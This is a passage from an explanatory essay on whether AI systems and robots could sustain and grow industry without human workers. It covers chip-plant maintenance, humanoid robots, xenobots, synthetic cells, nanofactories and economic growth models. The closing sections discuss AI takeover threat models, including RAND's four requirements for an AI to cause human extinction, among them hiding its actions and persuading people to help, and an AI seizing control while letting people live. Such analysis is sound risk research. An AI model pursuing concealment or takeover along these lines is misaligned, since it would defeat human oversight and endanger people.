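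SEMI blames this on incompatible equipment, data and packaging, and says that technology is not the obstacle. That is hard to reconcile with Warner's sealing rings. SEMI also writes standards for the industry, so it has a reason to see missing standards as the problem. Both explanations can be partly right, because a machine with a large handle and a cartridge that slides out takes less dexterity to service than one with forty small screws. But redesigned machines would help only as plants replaced the old ones, and robots that took over today's plants would still have to service the old machines.

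Unexpected faults are harder to automate than routine service. McKinsey's *Need to boost semiconductor fab efficiency?* describes a team tracing a fault by defining the problem, checking how often it occurs and how much damage it does, collecting the machine's past data, and returning to the machine to confirm what is going wrong. McKinsey says this approach can solve moderately complex problems, which make up about half of repair problems. Software could do most of the data work, but somebody still has to open the machine.

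The amount of labour would not be a great obstacle. Suppose a plant has 1,000 machines, and each needs two people for eight hours every four weeks. That is 4,000 hours of work a week, or full-time work for 100 people. Fifty robots could do it if they took twice as long but worked 160 hours a week. A robot company could already supply that many humanoids in a few days, but they would be useful only if they could do tasks such as fitting a sealing ring.

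Factories advertised as fully automated can still depend on human work. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry*, Won Lee of the packaging company Amkor points out that people may still supervise the control systems and maintain the equipment even when nobody works on the production floor.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee's thought experiment is about this kind of work. He imagines that all the chip workers, thousands of specialists in Taiwan, vanish, and that restarting the plants may take decades.

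Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AI systems to do this work, and Lee asked whether a plant without workers would make chips any faster. Clara Collier, the moderator, answered that the United States is short of trained people for new chip plants, and Cotra added that demand for AI chips is outgrowing what TSMC can make. Lee agreed that building more plants would be profitable. But he suspects that most routine tasks are already automated, and that American plants lack experts who can fix an unusual fault in the middle of the night. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to automate this expertise, but it is the hardest kind to record.

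Rare faults provide few examples to learn from. If a fault occurs in each machine about once in ten years and 500 such machines exist, there are about 50 cases a year. If ten rival companies own the machines and keep their records secret, each has records of about five of those cases. An AI trained in one company's plants might never see some faults, and it would have to reason about them from its general knowledge of the machine, as a good engineer would.

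Collier also asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where training an AI for one narrow process may not be worth the expense. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these jobs. She compares them with language models, which learned coding, essay writing and history at about the same time because their training covered all three.

Her other reply is that AI systems could relearn lost skills by experiment. People have done this before, which gives some idea of how long it takes. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing during the Second World War. Chinese reducer makers have become serious competitors to Japanese companies with decades more experience. Magnets are less encouraging. Their chemistry is well known, but the IEA lists gaps in practical knowledge outside China, including data for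 separating rare earths and the experience needed to make magnets that meet industrial specifications. It expects that in 2035 existing plants outside China, including their planned expansions, will meet well under 20% of demand outside China. Missing know-how explains only part of this shortfall, because high costs and scarce equipment also hold the plants back.

These cases suggest that "decades" is too pessimistic for many industries, though rubber and reducers are much simpler than advanced chips. The people in these cases could also hire experts, buy equipment and visit working plants. An AI that had lost every chip worker would have none of that help, and its own hardware would be wearing out. If 10% of its remaining chips failed each year, it would have 59% of them after five years and 12% after twenty. It could probably survive a relearning period as long as the rubber industry's,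 but one as long as Lee imagines would leave it with very little computing power.

Lee's argument therefore seems strongest for obscure processes that few companies bother to automate, and weakest for his own example, chip plants, which companies have a large financial incentive to automate. An AI would still need both the plants and the obscure processes, because a chip plant stops when any one of its essential chemicals or spare parts runs out.

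### Robots in robot factories

Robotic arms have helped make other robots at FANUC's plants for decades. Robot companies now promise that humanoids will do so too. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure both have aggressive plans for production lines "with robotic involvement". That phrase could describe a line where one humanoid carries boxes to human assemblers, so the work humanoids have been documented doing is better evidence of how much they contribute.

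| Company | Plan or claim | Documented so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | A million Optimus robots by the end of the decade | Production held up by magnet licences in 2025 |
| Agility Robotics | 10,000 humanoids a year at RoboFab, with 500 staff | About 150–500 a year |
| Figure | Robots on its production lines | More than 1,250 hours of loading parts at a BMW plant |
| AgiBot | Groups of robots at work in electronics and car-parts plants | 20,000 robots built by September 2026; loading machines and some assembly |
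| UBTECH | 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026 | Inspection, sorting and simple assembly in car factories |

UBTECH's founder, quoted by MERICS, says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". MERICS adds that most of them are used in small trials at a single station, and that they have trouble inserting small parts and connecting cables, which are a large part of assembling a robot. IT之家 reports that in December 2026 humanoids in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth expected in the first half of 2027. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing it for mass production, and setting up supply chains and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

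Galbot announced in March 2026 that it had successfully tested its humanoid robots on production lines of CATL, a leading maker of battery cells. CATL's batteries could end up in humanoids, so this is a small example of robots helping to make robot parts. But a successful test is weak evidence of how many hours the robots can work or how many people have to stand by.

Even if humanoids took over all the final assembly, they would do only a small part of the work that goes into a robot. If RoboFab reached its target of 10,000 robots a year with 500 people who each worked 2,000 hours, assembly would take 100 hours per robot. At 6,000 robots a year, the same staff would spend about 167 hours on each. Making the parts takes much more labour. If half of their price ends up as wages between the mine and the assembly line, at an average of $10 an hour, a $30,000 set of parts takes 1,500 hours of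 work and a $150,000 set takes 7,500.

These figures give a rough estimate of B, the labour needed to build a replacement robot, in the upkeep condition. For robots that last 10,000 working hours and work as fast as people, making the parts for replacements would take 15% to 75% of their labour. At half that speed, it would take 30% to 150%. At that speed, the cheaper robots could still replace themselves if they learned every job in the chain, but the expensive ones would wear out before they could make their successors.

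## Living cells and molecular machines as another route

A bacterium needs none of the thousands of factories that a humanoid robot depends on. The bacterium takes in simple chemicals, makes its own parts from them, replaces the parts that fail, and divides into two bacteria that can do the same. Some bacteria need only water, air, sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. Twenty doublings turn one bacterium into about a million, which can happen between morning and teatime, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientists take another step towards lab-made life*.

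Cells repair and reproduce themselves from raw materials without a factory, so a physical system can do this. It doesn't follow that a robot made of steel and silicon could, or that people or AI systems could design something new that does.

### What cells have that robots lack

A cell makes most of its working parts, the proteins, by a single process, whereas a robot industry needs different processes for gears, magnets, lenses and chips. A molecular machine called a ribosome reads a copy of a gene and joins small molecules called amino acids into a chain, in the order the gene specifies. The chain folds into a shape that depends on this order and lets it work as a pump, a motor, a strut or a catalyst. Cells use 20 standard amino acids, which contain only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur. To make a new kind of protein, a cell usually needs a new gene but no new machine, so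 it avoids the problem of the lunar factory, where each added part could require further machines.

Ribosomes make the proteins for other ribosomes. In bacteria, about a third of ribosomes are doing this, according to a biophysicist quoted in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*.

Cells also replace their parts continuously. They break down damaged proteins and reuse the amino acids, so they need no spares from outside. They correct errors in copying DNA, too. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong letter about once in every 100,000, which would mean 40 errors per copy in a bacterium with four million letters. Proofreading and repair reduce the rate to about one in a billion, so only about one copy in 250 contains an error.

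People can use this machinery without fully understanding it, as brewers used yeast for thousands of years. In the 2010s John Glass and his colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California made a bacterium with only 473 genes. It could reproduce, but they did not know what almost a third of the genes did. Ten years later, researchers still do not know what 60 or 70 of them do.

### Frog cells that gather other cells

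*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes small clusters of frog cells that collect loose cells into new clusters. Cells from early frog embryos naturally form spheres of about 3,000 cells, which grow tiny beating hairs and start to swim. Researchers call these spheres xenobots, after the frog's scientific name, *Xenopus laevis*.

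The researchers put 12 spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and, over five days, developed into new swimming spheres, which the researchers moved to another dish with more loose cells. Loose cells left without parent spheres formed no offspring.

The process soon died out. In four of five trials the spheres produced one generation, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller each time, until they were too small to swim.

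A computer program then looked for a better shape for the parents. It began with 16 random shapes, simulated how many generations each would produce, and replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. The best shape that the researchers could make was a C, whose opening traps loose cells. In three trials, C-shaped parents produced three generations on average and at most four, while the spheres had averaged 1.2. A fungus ended one trial early. Three trials are too few for a precise average, but the first-generation offspring were also larger, which fits the explanation that the C gathers bigger piles.

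The C-shaped parents produced spherical offspring because the researchers had sculpted the parents by hand and nothing in the cells recorded the shape. The improvement therefore came only from the shape of the first generation. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, passes on a description of its design.

The xenobots also received far more help than a bacterium gets. Each loose cell was already alive and far more complex than a Cornell cube, and the parents only had to sweep cells together. Xenobots do not eat but live for about 10 to 14 days on nutrients left over from the embryo, so frogs have to supply both the parts and the energy for every generation. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman writes that making a self-replicating robot this way took careful planning but essentially consisted of choosing a suitable material and shaping it well.

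Living material is better at repair than conventional robot parts. The survey *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which researchers cut xenobots about halfway through. The wounds closed within 15 minutes, and all the xenobots survived. Some plastics can also close a crack or a cut, but the motors and chips in today's robots do not heal.

### Robots with living muscles and neurons

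Muscle is an attractive actuator because it needs no magnets or reducers, the parts that ran short or would run short first in a robot industry. Muscle can also get stronger with use, while a motor wears down. The same survey reports this strengthening in one muscle-driven device.

*One step closer to the Terminator?* (Cawley, October 2026) reported on a robot from ETH Zurich whose living muscle is strong enough for it to jump, swim and grasp. *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles* (Thompson, December 2026) described walking robots from Northwestern University whose lab-grown muscles contain conductive fibres. The fibres stimulate the muscle and carry signals back, so a controller can adjust its commands and monitor the muscle's health.

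Other groups have added nerve cells. The Scientist's *Neurobots* describes xenobots that received cells that develop into neurons. The neurons formed active networks, and some of the neurobots swam in more complex patterns than ordinary xenobots. But each one developed a different network, a drawback for engineers who want every robot to behave the same way. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* that the company Cortical Labs has used living human neurons to control a robot dog.

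None of these robots makes another robot. People grow the tissue, keep it fed and free of infection, and connect it to electronics from a factory. Living muscle could replace some imported parts in a robot's body, but the robot would then need nutrients and would still need imported chips.

### A cell built from non-living parts

In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams announced SpudCell, a bubble of fatty membrane that contains enzymes, ribosomes and seven rings of DNA. The University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes it as built entirely from non-living chemical components. One of its genes makes a protein that attaches to "feeder" bubbles, which merge with the cell and deliver supplies. Another makes a protein that attracts other proteins to the outside of the membrane, where they crowd together until the membrane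 bends and splits in two.

Other researchers had made artificial cells that divided or copied DNA, but in SpudCell the DNA controls both growth and division. The origin-of-life researcher Jack Szostak, who was not involved, called it "an impressive step" in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*. The results appeared as a preprint, before peer review. In some of the multigeneration experiments, the team divided the cells mechanically, according to The Brighter Side of News' *First-ever synthetic cell grows, divides, replicates and could revolutionize biology*.

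Adamala says that SpudCells are not alive. They have no metabolism and cannot make ribosomes, which the feeder bubbles must supply. Like chips in plans for a lunar factory, ribosomes are essential to the system and among the hardest parts to make. Science News reports that nobody has yet made a working ribosome from scratch.

SpudCell's genome has about 90,000 pairs of DNA letters. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) proposed a minimum of 113,000 for a living cell that needed only small molecules as food. SpudCell's genome is smaller because people supply what many of the missing genes would make, not because its design is more efficient.

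SpudCell also passes on its DNA unreliably. It lacks the internal scaffold that helps natural cells share out their DNA, and after five generations only about 30% of the cells had all seven rings. If the rate of loss were constant, about 21% of the cells with a complete set would lose a ring in each generation, and fewer than 1% of cells would have all seven after 20 generations. The cells also stop working after a while, probably because their ribosomes become defective, according to the Progress Educational Trust.

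The team did show a limited form of evolution. They gave some cells a genetic change that made them merge with more feeders, and after five generations the changed cells had outcompeted the originals. But the researchers had to introduce the change themselves, because the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA makes too few errors to produce useful variation.

Adamala says that collaborators had to fly in for demonstrations to get particular techniques working, even though researchers in the field publish their methods openly. This supports Lee's point about tacit knowledge.

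### Drexler's nanofactory and Smalley's objections

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would work at the scale of a cell's machinery but without its water or proteins. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he described molecular assemblers, devices that would control chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions instead of letting them drift through a liquid and collide at random, as in ordinary chemistry. In his later design for a desktop-sized "nanofactory", tiny conveyors would bring molecules together at a chosen place and angle. Small devices would join the molecules into parts, and larger ones would assemble the parts into products, including more nanofactories.

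Drexler expects such factories to be extremely productive because their small machines move shorter distances. An arm moving at one metre per second takes a second to travel a metre but a millionth of a second to travel a micrometre.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat for enough of them to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men later debated the question.

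Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without them, and in a reaction the atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so they don't need to be held individually.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that the enzymes chemists know need water, and that biology cannot make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines could not make most modern technology in water, and that working without it would require a kind of chemistry nobody had. He also asked how the machine would detect damage and correct its errors.

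Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes or cells. Holding molecules in position would do much of an enzyme's work by making the right parts meet repeatedly and keeping the wrong ones apart. Chemists can already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water. He proposed to handle errors with safety margins and spare components, as other engineers do. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer could change the conditions or choose a different product.

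In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but not the one the designer wanted. Many atoms have to move in the right way at once, and he thought only an enzyme-like tool could guide them. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably with Drexler's method to be "very, very short".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. The Foresight Institute, which he cofounded, treats Smalley's remarks on enzymes as a concession, and The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that no critic had sustained a scientific case against him. But Smalley's last objection is serious, and the letters do not settle it. A nanofactory would need to make only its own parts, so even a short list of reactions might be enough, but those reactions would have to be very reliable. If a part takes 10,000 steps and each works 99.9% of the time, fewer than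 one part in 20,000 will be right. With one error per million steps, 99% of parts will be right.

Before these letters, researchers had used the sharp tips of microscopes to move single atoms and form individual chemical bonds, which shows that positional control works in some cases. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecular ring that moves along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It is far slower than a ribosome and can use its track only once. Nobody has demonstrated a nanofactory or an artificial machine that copies itself by positioning reactive molecules.

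Protein design has advanced much further. Drexler suggested in 2003 that engineers could start with molecular machines in liquid and use them to build more capable ones. AI programs can now design proteins that fold into new shapes, but these proteins mostly work in water, so they do not resolve Smalley's objection about materials.

### Whether AI could take a shortcut

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI could reach a technology like this before it had a full robot industry. Cotra imagines that AI systems far more intelligent than people could direct humans and robots in laboratory research and eventually develop small, "semi-biological" machines that copy themselves. She does not claim that this is the most likely route, but thinks it is hard to justify giving it a very low probability. In her essay on self-sufficient AI, she suggests that AI programs might eventually run inside microscopic,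 bacteria-like machines made from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Lee thinks enough intelligent AI systems would probably find a way eventually, but it could take a different paradigm and decades of development. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but even though birds show it is possible, engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy efficient as a bird.

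How much AI could speed up this work depends on whether progress is slow because researchers lack ideas or because experiments take time. Adamala started her laboratory in 2016 with a synthetic cell in mind and announced one ten years later. Each round of xenobot replication takes a week, so a project that needed 500 such experiments, one after another, would take almost ten years. An AI that chose experiments well enough to need only 50 would finish in about a year, but one that only analysed the results faster would save very little time.

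Simulation can replace some of the experiments, as it did in the search for better xenobot shapes. JCVI's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) describes a simulation of a minimal cell's life cycle, from copying its DNA to dividing. This lends some support to Cotra's view, though a simulated cell can mislead where nobody knows what a gene does. Lee's estimate of decades fits the record of human researchers, but that record is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

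A self-reproducing microbe would also not be enough to keep today's AI running. Large AI models need electricity and processors, and Smalley's point about silicon applies to any cell meant to make the processors. The machines would have to make chips, which cells cannot do, or compute in some other way. Living neurons can help control a robot dog, but that is far from running a large AI model.

Cells could be useful much sooner as part of a robot industry. Mining companies already use bacteria to release copper from low-grade ore, and Adamala hopes that synthetic cells will one day make fuels and industrial chemicals. Robots that could use cells to make some of their plastics, lubricants and solvents would still need a chip plant, but they would need fewer chemical plants, which Moore expected to be the hardest part of a self-reproducing machine.

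## How fast a self-reproducing robot industry could grow

If robots could do every job between the mine and the assembly line, their numbers would grow as fast as they could turn their output into more robots, machine tools and power stations. Today's industry is also limited by its supply of workers. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from ten more lathes, because nobody is free to run them. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that doubling every input should, in theory, double output, since a company can set up a second copy of whatever it already has. But companies can't manufacture more machinists. If robots ran the lathes, the workshop could help make its own workers, and each expansion would add to its capacity for the next.

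In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that economies now grow so slowly mainly because there are no workers to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, he writes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

### The balanced-growth model

Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. The basic equation is

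x = Ax + gBx.

Here x is yearly output, and A is the amount that production uses up per unit of output, such as the electricity that goes into steel. B is the stock of machines and buildings needed for each unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. g is a maximum because nobody consumes anything, so all output either goes into production or becomes new capital.

Suppose an economy with a single sector uses up half of its output and needs capital worth two years of output. If x is annual output and g is the growth rate, then x = 0.5x + 2gx, so g = 0.5/2, or 25% a year. New machines start producing at once, so growth compounds continuously and output doubles in (ln 2)/0.25 = 0.693/0.25, or about 2.8 years.

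Wear slows this growth. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, replacing it takes a tenth of the output, and growth falls to 20%. An economy that only just met the upkeep condition for robots would have no output left for growth.

Construction delays slow growth too, because the steel for a factory that opens next year must come from this year's smaller output. In the example without wear, a one-year delay would also reduce growth to about 20%. Each month of delay reduces growth more in an economy that grows faster.

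For a real economy, x lists the outputs of hundreds of industries, and A and B are tables that show, for example, how much steel each industry uses and how many machine tools it needs. To grow at the fastest rate it can sustain, the economy needs a particular mix of industries, all growing at that rate.

### Binder's estimate of about a year

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies this model to American data from 2017. It uses government tables of what 398 industries bought from one another, along with statistics on each industry's equipment and buildings, how quickly they wear out, and how many hours a week the plants run.

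He first treats labour as free and then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 humanoid that works almost around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. Data centres do the brain work and control the robots. A server with eight AI processors costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. He then raises the cost of mining and energy, adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and finally lets people consume part of the output. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates he gives.

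| Assumptions, added one at a time | Today's working hours (years) | Day and night, with normal stoppages (years) | No stoppages at all (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects robot factories to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of about a year if they reinvest everything. Data for other rich countries give similar results. With free labour and today's working hours, Germany would take 1.8 years to double and France one year.

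In such an economy, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change so much. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell similarly says that real GDP "is not a quantity". A yearly doubling of machinery would therefore not mean that people became twice as rich every year.

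### Faster methods and a slow start

Binder considers the one-year figure conservative because it is based on production methods designed around human workers. Later in the series he lets the methods change, but uses only techniques that exist or once existed. Robots need no offices or driver's cabs, and AI could run every plant nearly as well as the best one. Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the total for most of its life.

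Cheap robot labour would make some old production methods attractive again. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so a steel mill in 1947 needed more labour but less capital per ton of steel than a mill does today. Taking such changes together, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate deserves less confidence than the one-year figure because it combines several uncertain effects, a collection he himself calls a "grab bag".

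These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. If production became fully automatic tomorrow and people kept their present standard of living, the output of machinery and metals could double within months. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

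Energy limits growth more than any other sector because power stations need so much equipment for what they produce. He measures this by a sector's payback time, the time its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. An economy's yearly growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, in years, of any sector it depends on. In today's economy, the longest payback time is only about six weeks, for oil and gas extraction. If the economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the payback time of power generation would be about 1.6 years. That would limit growth to 64% a year, and the other sectors would lower the limit to 48%.

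Fossil fuels would therefore allow faster growth at first, but building four times today's capital would use up most of the recoverable oil. Burning enough coal to replace that oil would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder instead proposes a much flimsier solar panel, designed to last one year rather than 25. He calculates that with such panels, the economy could double in weeks if energy were the only limit. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He also thinks robots and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer.

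### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect growth to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It could use sensors on a worker to give advice on each task, and it could plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best would roughly double output, running every firm like the top firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double it again.

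These gains multiply only if they are independent, and productive firms are probably productive partly because they have good workers. Better planning also cannot make a furnace heat steel faster. A tenfold gain therefore seems high, but even a smaller one would matter, because this stage needs no new robots.

In the second stage, robots run the factories and make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, one of which uses figures for American manufacturing. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so at that rate they could replace all their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. This method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, whereas Binder's tables include them.

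The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. If a $100,000 humanoid does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of less than six months and adds that, with outside investment, the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and new factories take time to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the five months to between one and two years, then shorten that to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Their appendix gives about one year for each method but ends by suggesting "a few years".

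The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks because the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank him for pointing them to their first method. Their comparison with real products gives a more cautious estimate, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

They then expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, the number of robots might double between one and five times before robots become twice as easy to make, which would halve the doubling time. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and fifteen doublings, a 33,000-fold increase, take less than six years. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, fifteen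 take almost nine years. They acknowledge that a single kind of equipment that improved more slowly could hold back the rest.

The third stage depends on molecular machines, which nobody has yet shown to be feasible. Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks for this stage, based on how quickly animal populations can double: days for fruit flies and about six weeks for rats. But well-fed flies and rats multiply on food that comes from elsewhere, while an industry would also have to multiply whatever supplied its machines.

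### If AI cannot yet do every job

Both estimates assume that AI can already do every job, including the jobs that today's robots do badly. Someone who reposted an interview about the series, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That criticism is fair, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that full automation may never happen. The model does show that if it did, a shortage of ordinary machines would not keep growth at a few percent a year.

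The cost of AI labour is uncertain too. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. His pessimistic case multiplies the computing power per worker by only ten. If replacing a worker took a hundred times his central figure, a $425,000 server would replace 1.3 workers instead of 130. At the $70,000 a year he assumes for a worker, the server would take almost five years to pay for itself. He accepts that extremely high computing costs would slow growth, but expects them to fall quickly.

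Economists object more generally that if people and machines are complements, so that neither can easily replace the other, adding machines raises output only up to a ceiling. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, output stays below such a ceiling however much capital the economy adds, as long as the share of automated tasks stays the same. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) lets that share grow as the economy accumulates data and capital, so output can grow without limit even if people and machines are complements at any given moment. The disagreement is mostly about whether automation stalls before it reaches the last tasks.

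Binder replies that output could still grow a lot even if machines could not do a few of the tasks. Suppose 100 workers do 20 tasks, with five workers on each, and machines take over all but one. If all 100 move to the remaining task, output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the last task by then.

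This works if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but former lorry drivers would need years of training to trace a rare fault in a chip plant. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a further problem, using a model in which novices learn by working for experts. If machines do so much of the junior work that each expert employs no more than one novice, total output can never rise above a fixed limit. Before any machine has acquired a skill, companies could therefore automate the jobs in which people learn it.

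Even if Binder is right about the twentyfold growth, the economy would need people for the last task throughout that time. A robot industry could therefore grow very rapidly for years and still stop if its human workers disappeared.

### Chips and other critical parts

In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because chip making is very complex and slow to expand. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital and that the industry could compensate for long delays by making more.

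Suppose it takes two years to build a lithography machine and make its first chip, and the economy doubles every year. Machines started today must serve an economy four times the present size, so their makers need about four times the resources they would need without the delay. If that raised their share of output from 0.5% to 2%, the economy could easily spare the extra resources.

But this answer works only after growth is under way. In the first two years, the economy would have only the machines ordered before the boom, and paying more cannot speed up their delivery. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up, though these would hardly be enough for large AI models.

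Binder also conceded that grouping chips into a larger sector could hide a bottleneck in their supply. The same is true of other parts. He models the robot industry as a weighted average of four existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Precision reducers have no separate entry, although current world output would be enough for only about half a million humanoids a year.

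Suppose the output of every robot part can double each year, except for one gearbox, worth 1% of the robot, whose output can double only every three years. The sector's average growth would still be close to doubling every year, but after three years there would be eight times as many of the other parts and only twice as many gearboxes, so robot production would only have doubled. Engineers could often design around the gearbox, but the tables cannot show how long that would take. The tables also treat the American economy as closed, so the model in effect assumes that the United States could make imported parts using its present methods.

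### Permits, land and customers

Forethought, the research group that published the interview with Binder, summarises his result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Delays alone would probably not prevent rapid growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, if plants run day and night, raising the average delay for buildings from zero to two years lengthens the doubling time only from about 11 months to 17. A two-year average corresponds to about four years of construction, because materials arrive throughout construction, the last of them shortly before the building opens. Waiting for a permit should slow growth even less, since builders can wait to buy the steel until they have it.

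A yearly limit on permits would be more serious, because it would make growth linear, as a fixed supply of imported parts would. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* discusses the federal permits that chip plants in the United States can need. The estimate of four to eight months assumes no regulatory delay.

Binder argues that regulation could not restrain builders for long, because they would move to a more permissive state or country, which would then grow rich. This seems right for ordinary factories but less convincing for chips, since a permissive country would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands, and governments could restrict their sale.

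Land would run out much later. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and by Binder's figures his thin solar panels could supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. Doubling today's power use eight times would require covering about three-quarters of that land. People would object long before that, but several doublings would fit on a few percent of the land.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that someone who landed on an alien planet and built automated factories could keep doubling them whether or not the native animals wanted the products. The first reader answered that he meant a world where people stay in control. Companies that sell to people do need customers, but a government in an arms race could order machines without limit,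 and machines that worked only to make more machines would need no customers.

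## Whether dependence on human labour protects people from AI

Until robots can run the power stations, mines and chip plants, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and, after some years, its chips. This dependence seems to protect people. Even Cotra, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, partly agrees, writing that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us".

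AI's dependence on human labour could protect people in two ways. An AI's machines might stop working before it had killed everyone, or the AI might hold back because it wanted to survive. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, one speaker makes the first argument, expecting AI to become superintelligent before it can survive without human infrastructure. If such an AI brought down civilisation, it would die out and some people would survive, but its dependence on human labour would not have prevented the collapse.

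### RAND's four requirements

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether an AI that tried to cause human extinction could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tested it by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible.

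They also identified four things that an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail. The fourth is necessary because some people would still be alive when society began to collapse, so the AI would have to keep acting. It would not have to be self-sufficient, however. If it needed two more years, equipment that lasted two years would be enough, even if all of it then broke down for good.

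Critics objected that a far more capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to three dangers people already know about. They also pointed out that those who seize power rarely do so by killing the whole population. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940, after the bombing of Rotterdam, with nearly all of its people still alive. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later what to do with people. A fair reply is that RAND deliberately asked only about extinction, but the study therefore offers little reassurance about an AI that takes control and lets people live.

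### A gamble on untested skills

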